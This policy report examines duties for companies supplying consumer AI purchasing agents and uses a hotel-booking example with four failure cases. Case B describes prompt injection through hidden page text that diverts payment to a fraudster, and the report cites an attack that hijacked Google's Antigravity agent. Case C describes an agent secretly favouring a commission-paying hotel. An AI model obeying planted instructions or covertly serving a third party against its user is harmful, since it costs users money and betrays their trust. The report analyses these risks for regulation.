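# Minimum Safety and Transparency Standards for the Companies Behind Consumer AI Agents

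## What consumer agents do and which companies stand behind them

A consumer agent is an AI system that takes actions on behalf of a private person, such as buying goods, booking travel, paying bills or managing accounts. The person says what they want in ordinary language, and the software searches, chooses and completes the transaction. Several companies usually supply the parts of this service. One develops the AI model, another may build the shopping app around it, and shops, banks and card networks handle the rest. Minimum standards are duties that the law could place on the companies that supply the model and run the service. They might cover how safely the agent works, how well it resists attack, what its provider discloses, what permission it needs, whose interests it serves, and what happens when a fault appears after release.

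*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a paper by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes agents as systems that perceive their surroundings, decide and act, whereas today's chatbots mostly generate responses. A chatbot that looks up tonight's room prices is still a chatbot on the account in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the UK's competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators coordinate. On that account, it becomes an agent when it uses those prices inside a loop of planning and acting, often by operating other software. If a chatbot wrongly describes a room as refundable, the user can still read the hotel's terms before paying, but if an agent makes the same mistake and books the room, the user may first learn of it from a card statement.

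A consumer agent is supposed to act for the person who instructed it, whereas a hotel chain's customer-service agent acts for the hotel, even when it changes a guest's reservation or processes a refund. The distinction is less clear when a marketplace offers shoppers its own agent, because the marketplace then has a reason to steer purchases towards its own products. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, therefore separates agents inside a marketplace from independent agents and from agents that come with an operating system.

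None of these is a legal category in the EU. The AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, does not define "agent" (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). It regulates "AI systems", and an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of one.

### Five levels of autonomy

The DRCF sets out five levels of agent, which differ in how much they do without asking. A *tool* does only what the user asks, such as summarising a hotel's cancellation policy. An *assistant* plans a few steps and proposes, for example, a hotel room, but leaves the booking to the user. An *operator* completes a bounded task once the user has authorised it, handles routine problems and reports back. A *collaborator* starts work unprompted, perhaps after finding a conference in the user's calendar, and asks for approval only for high-impact decisions. An *autonomous actor* makes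 decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

In March 2026 the DRCF classed most practical deployments as assistants or operators and called the top two levels largely theoretical. An agent that books and pays for a hotel on request is an operator, even if it must ask for a fingerprint before paying.

The DRCF's scale draws on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The two scales share some terms, but "operator" refers to the software on the DRCF's scale and to the human in the paper. The paper also treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A company with a very capable model can still make its agent stop and ask before paying, so a rule that requires it to ask does not require a weaker model.

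### From instruction to confirmation

A user might ask an agent for two nights in a New York hotel, refundable, under $250 a night. The agent relies on a foundation model, a large AI model on which many different products are built and which EU law calls a "general-purpose AI model". The *model provider* develops this model and supplies it to others or uses it in its own products. The *agent provider* offers the finished agent to consumers. The *agent platform* is the service on which agents are built, offered or run, such as a developer interface, app store, browser or operating system. The *destination service* is the shop, bank, airline or website on which the agent acts.

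| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user types the request and its limits | The agent provider, which designs the app and decides whether software enforces the $250 limit or merely passes it on as text |
| Planning | The foundation model breaks the request into steps | The model provider, which trained the model, and the agent provider, which gives it standing instructions |
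| Reading | The agent opens hotel and booking pages | The destination services, which publish the pages and can shut agents out, and the agent platform, which decides what the agent can reach |
| Choice | The agent compares rooms and picks one | The model provider and the agent provider, which may add ranking rules of its own |
| Payment | The agent submits a means of payment | The payment network and the card issuer, with the agent provider if it runs the wallet |
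| Confirmation | The hotel issues a booking with its terms, and the agent reports back | The destination service, then the agent provider |

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, offers agents to consumers and lets other companies place apps inside the service. On 13 November 2026 it added a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet was initially available to US Pro subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent pays without access to the actual card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes how the user reviews the items, total and card and approves the purchase, for example with a fingerprint, after which the payment network issues a token that stands in for the card number.

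Other purchases involve a longer chain of companies. OpenAI launched "Instant Checkout" in autumn 2025 but soon moved checkout into the apps that other companies run inside ChatGPT, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). PhocusWire lists Expedia, Booking.com, Skyscanner and the hotel group Accor among the travel companies with such apps. A booking made that way could involve OpenAI, a travel intermediary, a hotel and a card network. When Radisson and Motel 6 launched ChatGPT apps in July 2026, guests could use them to find hotels but had to pay elsewhere, according to Constantin's *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (2026).

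Destination services can also refuse agents altogether. United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026 that it would bar personal AI agents from booking flights, saying that sharing login details can expose sensitive information and that agents may make unintended purchases. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents, while other retailers set different limits.

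Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent runs on another company's model, the AI Act already regulates the model and the system built on it as two separate objects, with separate obligations for the provider of each. The companies involved also have different information. If a user asks for a refundable hotel room, the hotel sees the booking but not the word "refundable" in the request. A company that only supplies the model may never learn which room the agent booked. Usually only the agent provider has both the instruction and the outcome.

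### One booking, four failures

The New York booking can go wrong in at least four ways, and they call for different remedies.

In case A, the agent misreads the request and books a non-refundable room at $600 a night. The stay costs $1,200, but the user had allowed less than $500. Nobody attacked or bribed the agent, and the hotel sold the room at its listed price to what looked like a willing customer.

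In Case B, a fraudster hides a false notice on a web page, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that payment for the hotel now goes to a different account, and the agent sends $480 there. This is *prompt injection*, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows it instead of its user. The attack is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text, and can process the page's contents as instructions. How often it succeeds depends on the agent and its defences. A spending limit of $250 a night would not have stopped the payment, because $480 for two nights is $240 a night.

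In case C, the agent picks a room at $245 a night over an equal one at $190 because the more expensive hotel pays the agent provider a commission. Nothing appears to go wrong, since the room is refundable and under the limit, but the user loses $110 over two nights and never sees the cheaper offer. The CMA warns of this sort of conduct in *Agentic AI and consumers*, where it says that an agent may not be a "faithful servant".

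In Case D, a model update makes a working agent ignore the word "refundable", and 40,000 users lose $90 each. The losses total $3.6 million, but few users will go to court over $90. If the model provider issued the update, the agent provider may have changed nothing itself and may not know that anything has changed.

An approval screen like the one in OpenAI's wallet would help more in some cases than in others. In case A, a user who sees a total of $1,200 will probably not approve it. In case B the total looks right, and in case C everything looks right. In case D the outcome depends on whether the screen shows the cancellation terms and whether the user reads them.

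### Three legal tools and the idea of a baseline

*Rules before sale* require a company to meet certain requirements before it offers a product. The company or an outside body may have to verify that the product meets them, a procedure called conformity assessment. The EU's AI Act takes this approach for the systems it classes as high-risk. It sets essential requirements, and technical standards turn them into specifications that engineers can apply. Such rules can work before anyone has suffered a loss. A test on a few thousand trial bookings would show how often an agent breaks a price limit, as in case A. Case D is harder because the software changes between passing the test and losing the money. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably after release cannot currently satisfy the Act.

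*Liability after harm* makes a company pay for losses after they occur. It requires no inspector or advance list of everything that might go wrong, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care. But it works only if the victim notices the loss, can show who caused it and finds the claim worth bringing. The user in case C will not notice the loss, and the users in case D each have too little at stake to bring a claim. Even in case A, it is unclear who the defendant would be. Busch finds that existing EU rules offer little guidance on how to divide such a loss among the consumer, agent provider and trader, and that they leave open whether an agent can accept a payment obligation for its user. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that consumers expect the AI platform to take responsibility for an agent's mistaken purchase, though they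 are not confident that anyone will protect them.

Under *supervision*, an authority monitors companies while their products are in use, without waiting for a lawsuit, and may demand information, order changes or impose fines. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) advises businesses that use agents to have people review the agents' performance regularly and to fix problems promptly. Breaches of consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its global annual turnover, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). A supervisor can examine thousands of transactions, so it has the best chance of finding the commission in case C or the $3.6 million in case D. It can also use its own agents, as the CMA already does to look for drip pricing, the practice of adding fees during a purchase. However, supervision is limited by the information that reaches the authority.

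Any of the three tools can enforce a *baseline standard*, a minimum that every covered provider must meet, whatever it promises its customers. OpenAI's security check for every purchase is voluntary, so it is not a baseline. OpenAI could withdraw it, and its choice doesn't bind competitors. If the law required the same check, competitors would have to run it too, and no provider could remove it through its terms of service. Providers could still do more than the minimum. The minimum can also differ between products. Busch argues that an agent that needs the consumer's confirmation at every step should not face the same rules as one that transacts alone.

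### How far consumers use and trust agents

Advice from AI is now common. In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that about half use chatbots. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* reports that nearly half of online shoppers had used AI to research their latest purchase, based on a Visa-backed survey of 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

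Few people appear to have used purchasing agents. The University of St.Gallen's *AI agents in online retail* (2026) reports a survey of just under 3,000 people in Switzerland, Germany and Austria. It puts the share who have used an agent to help with online shopping at about 5% in its text but about 15% in its summary, so the actual share is uncertain. Just over a fifth of respondents trusted agents to search, filter and compare reliably, but only 5% trusted them with the whole purchase.

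Other surveys show the same drop between help and payment:

- Signicat, a digital identity company, found that 65% welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information, while 69% were uncomfortable letting AI buy for them. Gibson (2026), in *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf*, adds that 19% would trust it with a small purchase and 8% with a large one. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳* (2026), gives the sample: 4,050 account holders in nine European countries who had applied for a financial product in the past year.
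- Riskified, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 2,000 consumers in the US and the UK. Some 61.5% had used AI to discover products, and 55% were not comfortable with agents buying for them, according to Digital Transactions' *Many Consumers Say ‘No Thanks’ to Agent-Based Payments* (2026).
- Accenture, a consultancy, asked 25,590 consumers in 16 countries. Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases* reports that 74% would trust a personal agent to shop and 9% would allow fully autonomous purchases.

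By contrast, 69% of more than 2,000 US consumers surveyed by Croud, a marketing agency, said they would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). The wording of the question probably explains part of the difference. Someone who would let software reorder detergent but not book a hotel could truthfully agree to "something", and routine purchases did attract the most trust in Croud's results. Most of these surveys also come from companies with something to sell, and they record what people expect to do, which is a poor guide to what they will do once they can use a product.

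Even some people who already use AI doubt the loyalty of shopping agents. In March 2026, the advertising company Horizon Media surveyed 1,000 "AI-active" US consumers. Chain Store Age reported that 76% thought shopping agents should work for them, but 27% believed they do.

Busch cites estimates that agents could handle between 10% and 20% of e-commerce transactions by 2030, while the St.Gallen researchers, writing in June 2026, expected no fundamental change within twelve months. Busch judges it more dangerous to delay regulation than to act while use is low, even though early rules may misjudge a technology whose course is still uncertain. Busch's reason is that the EU wrote its main platform laws only after the large platforms had consolidated and intervention had become difficult and costly.

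## Which company should carry which duty

A legislator who accepts Busch's case for acting early still has to decide which companies should carry which duties. If a rule required every company behind the New York booking to guard against every failure, each would pay for precautions that one of them could have taken alone. The standard answer in law and economics is to place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called that party the "cheapest cost avoider".

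### The cheapest-preventer argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The law should keep down the total of two costs, the harm that occurs and the precautions against it.
2. Companies differ in what it costs them to prevent a given harm, because they control different parts of the service and know different things about it.
3. A company that bears neither the duty nor the loss has little reason to take even a cheap precaution, and the people who do bear the loss cannot easily pay or persuade it to.
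4. Legislators can tell, at least roughly, which company has the cheapest precaution that works.
5. So the law should place the duty on that company.

Premise 1 leaves out fairness. Someone may think the secret commission in case C is wrong even if stopping it would cost more than the $110 the user loses, and nothing in the argument answers that objection. Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that model providers generally have more expertise and money, while the companies that build and run agents know more about how people use them. Premise 3 explains why the law has to choose which company carries the duty. If guests could bargain with every company at no cost, they would pay for the cheapest precaution, whichever company had to take it, but in practice they click "accept" without bargaining.

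Premise 4 is the weakest. Suppose that 100 agent providers build on the same model and that an update breaks one of their agents, as in case D, at a cost of $3.6 million. The model provider could catch the fault before release for $500,000. If each agent provider had to spend $50,000 to catch it in its own product, together they would spend $5 million, which is more than the loss. But if each could catch it with a few hundred trial bookings costing $2,000 in total, they would spend only $200,000, less than the model provider. Apart from the loss, these figures are invented, and a legislator will rarely have real ones.

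Some harms also have no single cheapest preventer, because two companies hold precautions that each catch what the other misses.

### The four failures, company by company

| Failure | Model provider | Agent provider | Hotel, platform or payment network | Cheapest preventer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: room over the limit and non-refundable | Can train the model to follow limits more reliably | Can compare price and terms with the request before paying | A card issuer can enforce a cap if it receives one; the hotel never sees the limit | Agent provider |
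| B: payment to a fraudster | Can train the model to resist planted instructions | Can restrict whom the agent may pay | A payment network can refuse suspicious payees; a platform can block known bad sites | Model provider and agent provider together |
| C: hidden commission | Plays no part unless it also ranks the hotels | Agreed to the commission and can refuse or reveal it | The hotel pays the commission and knows of it | Agent provider |
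| D: faulty update | Can test the update and warn its customers | Can repeat its trial bookings, if it knows about the update | Sees only ordinary bookings | Model provider for the warning, agent provider for the retest |

Case A is the easiest to assign. A few lines of ordinary software can check that $600 is more than $250, whereas training cannot guarantee that a model will always respect the limit. In case C, the agent provider needs no engineering, and its main cost is the lost commission.

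Case B divides the responsibility. Gardhouse and colleagues think that model providers have far more leverage over misuse than the businesses that deploy agents, because providers decide when to release a capability, who may use it and which security measures to build in. But Gardhouse and colleagues also describe how attackers got Google's Antigravity agent to steal login details and code by hiding instructions in a website. Google makes its own models, so control over the model was evidently not enough. A list of permitted payees would have stopped the $480 payment whether or not the model acted on the notice, although it would also stop some legitimate payments to hotels that the agent had never dealt with.

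In case D, the agent provider knows that the word "refundable" matters to its users, and the model provider knows that the model is about to change. Neither can prevent the loss cheaply without the other's information, so the most useful duty may be to share it.

### For and against duties on model providers

Only the model provider can inspect the model fully and retrain it, and if it also hosts the model, its fixes reach every product that uses the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the examples of a model that reproduces sensitive training data or generates prohibited content. A safeguard in the model handles these problems more reliably than overlapping safeguards in a hundred agents. The same reasoning applies to resistance to prompt injection, which every agent that reads web pages needs.

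The main argument against this is that a model provider cannot foresee every use, because some risks arise only once an agent provider combines the model with particular tools and permissions. Anthropic encountered this problem when its model Claude ran a small vending business in the company's office. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Anthropic knew both the model and the task and still did not anticipate how customers would persuade the agent to make losing deals. A company that sells model access to thousands of developers knows far less about each task.

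A second objection is that companies with harmless products would help pay for tests they don't need. If every foundation model had to pass a hotel-booking test, a company that uses a model to summarise recipes would pay more for it. The danger in case A comes largely from permission to spend money, which the agent provider grants. The objection is strong against duties that concern a particular task, but much weaker against a duty to announce that a model has changed, which costs little and helps the recipe company too.

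Placing only light duties on everyone else also causes problems. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act because businesses that deploy high-risk agents have few performance duties beyond logging and monitoring, although they choose the tools and permissions and so have perhaps the most control over what an agent does. A better division gives the model provider the duties that are the same for every product, and the agent provider those that depend on the agent's purpose.

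### Three ways of supplying an agent

When a ChatGPT user books through OpenAI's wallet, OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent. It then matters little how the law divides duties between model developer and agent provider, because OpenAI pays for precautions in either role and can choose the cheaper one. The law can specify the required result and let OpenAI decide how to achieve it.

EU supervision now reflects this arrangement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act. It makes the AI Office, the Act's enforcement body inside the European Commission, the sole supervisor under the Act when the same company or corporate group provides an AI system and developed its underlying model. Exceptions include certain systems from financial institutions. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose periodic penalty payments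 on a company that refuses. But it can enforce only the Act's duties, few of which concern an ordinary booking agent.

A three-person company that buys access to a model cannot retrain the model, but it can write the price check for case A, so its size is no reason to excuse it from that duty. Requiring it to prove that the model resists prompt injection would be much harder to justify. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the duties for the model stay with its original developer. In the UK, though, a business is responsible to its customers for an agent it bought from another company.

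The small company can adapt the model without becoming a model provider itself, unless its modification needs more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A small developer will almost never approach that threshold. A company that exceeds it must provide documentation only for its own changes, unless the model is one of the most powerful, in which case the company takes on all the additional duties for such models.

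The rules on what the small company can demand from its supplier are less satisfactory. Model providers must give the businesses that build on their models a "good understanding" of what the models can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty underspecified, since a provider might report strong general performance with a few broad caveats, and the buyer has few ways to insist on more. The European Union's Omnibus calls for a written agreement on information and technical access between a supplier and the company that uses its model, but only if the finished system is high-risk, which a hotel agent usually will not be.

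The argument is hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. A user might combine such a model with free agent software on a laptop and give it a card number, in which case no company runs the service. Case D becomes less likely because the user's copy changes only when the user changes it, but for the same reason, a fix does not reach copies that people have already downloaded. The user may now be the party who can most easily prevent case A, but a legal duty on the user would protect nobody. The card issuer can still cap spending, and the agent software's developer can still include a price check.

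EU legislators have already adjusted one duty for providers that lose control of a system after release. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against generating them. Its recitals suggest that a provider that keeps control through a website or platform could track misuse. They also make later corrections depend on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. A similar rule for consumer agents would require an open-weight developer to test before release and publish known weaknesses, but not to make repairs it cannot deliver.

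According to the Future of Life Institute, current law does not require providers of open-source models to give documentation to developers who build on their models, unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk.

### Whom the laws on model providers reach

The EU, California and New York decide which model providers to regulate largely by the number of arithmetic operations used to train their models.

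The EU sets the lowest threshold. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or certain kinds of media. Every provider of such a model has documentation and copyright duties. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

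The Omnibus, in force since July 2026, did not change these duties. The Commission's procedural rules followed on 10 August 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules govern how the Commission gains technical access to a model, appoints independent experts and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. A cheated hotel guest cannot use the duties or the rules directly, because the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue under it.

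Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, requires them always to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Providers must also look for other risks that could significantly affect the EU market and spread through many products. An injection attack that emptied users' wallets through a dozen popular agents might meet that test. One booking at $600 a night does not, and the $3.6 million in case D probably doesn't either.

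California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a higher threshold and a narrower purpose. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also covers open-weight developers, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying or modification.

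SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by scale and by conduct. The model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. It must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
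- evade the control of its developer or user.

Theft here includes theft by false pretence, but in case B the fraudster deceives the agent, and the loss is $480. In case D, at $90 each, a faulty update would have to affect more than 11 million users to pass $1 billion. Even then, neither overlooking the word "refundable" nor overspending on a card would be a crime. The legislature did mention consumer protection among its aims, and it acknowledged that smaller developers' models might need further legislation later. From January 2027, a state department must review the thresholds every year.

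New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier version also required computing costs above $100 million, but the final one matches California's thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that both laws define catastrophic risk the same way. New York's act also creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, but the office doesn't cover card losses because its job is to enforce this act.

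It would be unfair to blame either statute for this. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* contrasts RAISE with most other state AI laws and bills, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Complying with SB 53 does not mean that a model provider has met a general safety standard that also covers shopping. The state laws also face a political risk. A presidential order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

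### Whether the AI Act fits agents

Unlike the two state laws, the AI Act also regulates finished AI systems, so it might cover the booking by regulating the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it applies to agents but fits them poorly. They say the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that it is obvious who holds each duty. An agent's risks depend on its tools and permissions. A hotel agent that gains access to the user's bank account becomes more dangerous, but its model and stated purpose have not changed, so the Act does not necessarily impose heavier duties. The companies that make an agent's tools may count as neither model providers nor system providers, in which case the Act relies mainly on contracts to cover them.

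They also examine the Act's performance requirements for high-risk systems, which are accuracy, robustness and consistency. Accuracy presupposes a right answer, and many of the tasks people give agents have none. That objection is good if the user asks for "a nice hotel", but weak in case A, where anyone can check whether the room is refundable and costs less than $250.

Nannini and colleagues argue the opposite, that the existing categories can cover agents. They think legislators left "agent" undefined deliberately, so that the Act would not need rewriting whenever the technology changes. The legal requirements depend on the agent's field of use, its actions and the people whose rights those actions affect. A provider should therefore begin with a complete inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. Nannini and colleagues also criticize earlier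 legal scholarship for overlooking the technical standards that will supply much of the detail. But most of these standards were still unpublished drafts in early 2026, and the AI Office had not yet issued guidance specifically on agents.

The two papers disagree about whether standards and inventories can keep up with software whose risks change in use. Nannini and colleagues partly concede the other paper's position with their conclusion about untraceable drift.

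Much of this dispute does not affect the hotel booking. Gardhouse and colleagues concentrate on agents that run on a systemic-risk model and also count as high-risk, and booking hotels is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A general-purpose agent might still qualify because of other things it can do, such as screening job applicants. To avoid this, its provider would have to exclude such uses clearly and consistently under draft Commission guidelines of May 2026, and a bare disclaimer would not be enough. The high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The risk management they require covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not include overspending on a user's card.

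### How providers' terms shift responsibility to users

Providers write the contracts that fill gaps in the law. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms that six chat services offer to consumers in the EU: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. They collected 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025 and used them to answer 59 questions, such as who is liable for outputs and whether the company promises any level of quality. Two people from a team of four annotated each service. In 57 instances only one of the pair recorded a piece of information, and in 29 their answers differed. A colleague with experience of legal terms then reviewed the text with them to resolve these differences.

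All six services make the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs meet the provider's rules, and liable for those outputs, particularly to third parties. None of the services accepts liability for outputs or explains how users could control them. None promises accuracy, performance or stability, and paying users get the same terms as free users. All six reserve the right to change the service without notice, although they announce changes to the terms 30 days ahead. These terms would allow the update in case D.

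These clauses undermine premise 3 of the cheapest-preventer argument, because a company that can pass the loss to its users has much less reason to prevent it. They are also harsher on users of an agent than on users of a chatbot, because an agent may pay before the user sees anything. If an agent provider copied the clauses and a court treated a booking as an "output", the user in case A would bear the whole loss. A duty on the agent provider would therefore have to be a baseline standard, which terms of service cannot override.

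Pandit and colleagues studied chat services and left out business contracts, so their results do not show whether a small developer gets better terms from its model supplier. Some of the companies have since revised their documents, but a preliminary check found that several of the main problems remained. A company's terms may also claim more than a court would uphold. Five of the six services acknowledge the consumer's local law, while DeepSeek's terms apply only Chinese law, which the researchers consider unfair under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms. They also consider several of the other services' clauses potentially unfair under the directive and call on consumer authorities to investigate.

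## Whether existing consumer-protection law is enough

The guest who lost money on the New York booking may not need a law about AI. The US, the UK and the EU already forbid businesses to mislead consumers or treat them unfairly, and none of them exempts a business because it used software. If these laws already protect the guest, a new baseline standard would add costs and little else. The case for leaving the law alone has four premises:

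1. Existing consumer law reaches the companies that supply the agent.
2. It covers conduct that nobody intended.
3. It recognises the kind of harm that agents cause.
4. The prospect of a penalty afterwards makes companies take enough care beforehand.

The conclusion needs all four, and each holds for some versions of the booking better than for others.

### Which companies the law reaches

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by the UK's consumer regulator, the CMA, on 9 March 2026, states most plainly that businesses are as responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies it. Davey and Derkacz, of the law firm Cripps, note that this guidance is not statutory, but they read it as a sign that the CMA will not accept an agent's autonomy or technical complexity as an excuse.

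The guidance has four steps. A business should tell customers that they are dealing with an AI agent if that might affect their decisions. It should train the agent to respect consumers' rights and test it before use. A person should then review the agent's work regularly, and the business should fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. A business that breaks the underlying law may have to pay a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and compensate the consumers affected.

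Most of this advice concerns agents that a business uses to deal with its customers. The CMA's typical uses are answering queries, processing refunds, recommending products and running marketing campaigns, and three of its four worked examples involve an agent of that sort. The exception is a deal-comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest match. The CMA expects the results to fit the customer's criteria and the service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. These disclosures would expose the commission in case C. But none of the examples involves an agent that makes payments, so they don't cover spending limits or who bears the cost when an agent books a $600 room on a $250 instruction.

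In the US, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he objected to language that treats agents as people, arguing that it helps companies escape liability for outcomes they caused. He said nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone told it to do.

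That comparison suits a company that sends out its own agents, but it fits a consumer agent poorly because the consumer gives the instructions. It also assumes that the tool followed its instructions, which it did not do in case A. In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes a shopping agent, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held in the summer of 2026 that the user who directs the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). The ruling concerned a hacking statute, and it helps users who want to bring their own agent to a shop. But a provider could use the same reasoning to argue that the guest, not the company, booked the room.

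Model providers are harder to reach, since many of them have no dealings with the consumer. The FTC tested how far its powers extend up the supply chain in 2024, when it obtained a consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Commissioners Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. They argued that the law on unfair practices requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and that punishing a developer because other people could use a general-purpose tool to deceive would stretch the agency's authority and chill innovation. By the end of 2025, Ferguson was in charge and the FTC had set the order aside, concluding that the original action had not met the legal requirements and had placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

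The Rytr reasoning does not help the agent provider in case A, because the agent harmed its own user without anyone misusing it. It is more useful to the model provider in case B, which could argue that a fraudster caused the loss by abusing a general-purpose product. The FTC's present leadership would probably want evidence of actual losses before pursuing a model provider in such a case.

### Harm that nobody intended

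Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the two adjectives have separate tests. Under the FTC's policy statement of 1983, a company deceives if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if the matter is material, which means likely to affect their choices. The Act itself defines an unfair practice by three conditions:

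- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Neither test requires proof of intent. If a provider advertises an agent that "never goes over your budget" and the agent regularly does, the provider deceives its users even if it believed the claim. The unfairness test can also cover a company that was the victim of a crime. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to sue the hotel group Wyndham over weak security that had let hackers steal guests' card details. Case B is similar because the agent's poor defences let a fraudster take the $480.

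EU law is at least as broad. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers practices before, during and after a transaction, and it applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. It prohibits misleading statements and omissions, aggressive practices and a list of specific practices. A general clause also prohibits any other practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied the directive to UPC, a cable company that had given a customer a wrong date, which caused the customer to pay for extra days. The court held that this was a misleading practice even though it affected only one person, and regardless of whether the company had acted deliberately.

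Consumer law mostly avoids a problem that hacking law has with autonomous software. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony in which the law professor Paul Ohm explained that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to access a computer intentionally, which is hard to apply to software that acts autonomously.

Another problem with the unfairness test is that nobody has settled how much care it requires of an agent provider. No agent gets every booking right. Suppose, with invented figures, that one booking in 1,000 goes wrong at an average cost of $500, so the average injury is 50 cents per booking. Suppose also that the agent saves the user $3 worth of time on each booking. If the "practice" is offering the agent, its benefits are six times the injury and the practice is not unfair. But if a price check costing one cent per booking would prevent most of the errors, and the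 "practice" is offering the agent without that check, the only benefit is the cent saved and the injury is many times larger.

A court could accept either description, and the provider would not know which until the case was decided. A rule requiring the price check would settle the matter before launch. This uncertainty is a better argument for a baseline than the false claim that existing law excuses accidents.

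### Lost money as a legal harm

Consumer law has always dealt with small sums, such as a $90 loss, which the state laws on catastrophic AI risk don't cover. Under long-standing FTC policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so case D, with its 40,000 users, easily qualifies. In 2016 a federal court held that Amazon had acted unfairly by charging parents, without their informed consent, for purchases their children made inside apps. That ruling is a useful precedent because an agent that overlooks the word "refundable", like a child tapping buttons in a game, spends the account holder's money in a way they never agreed to.

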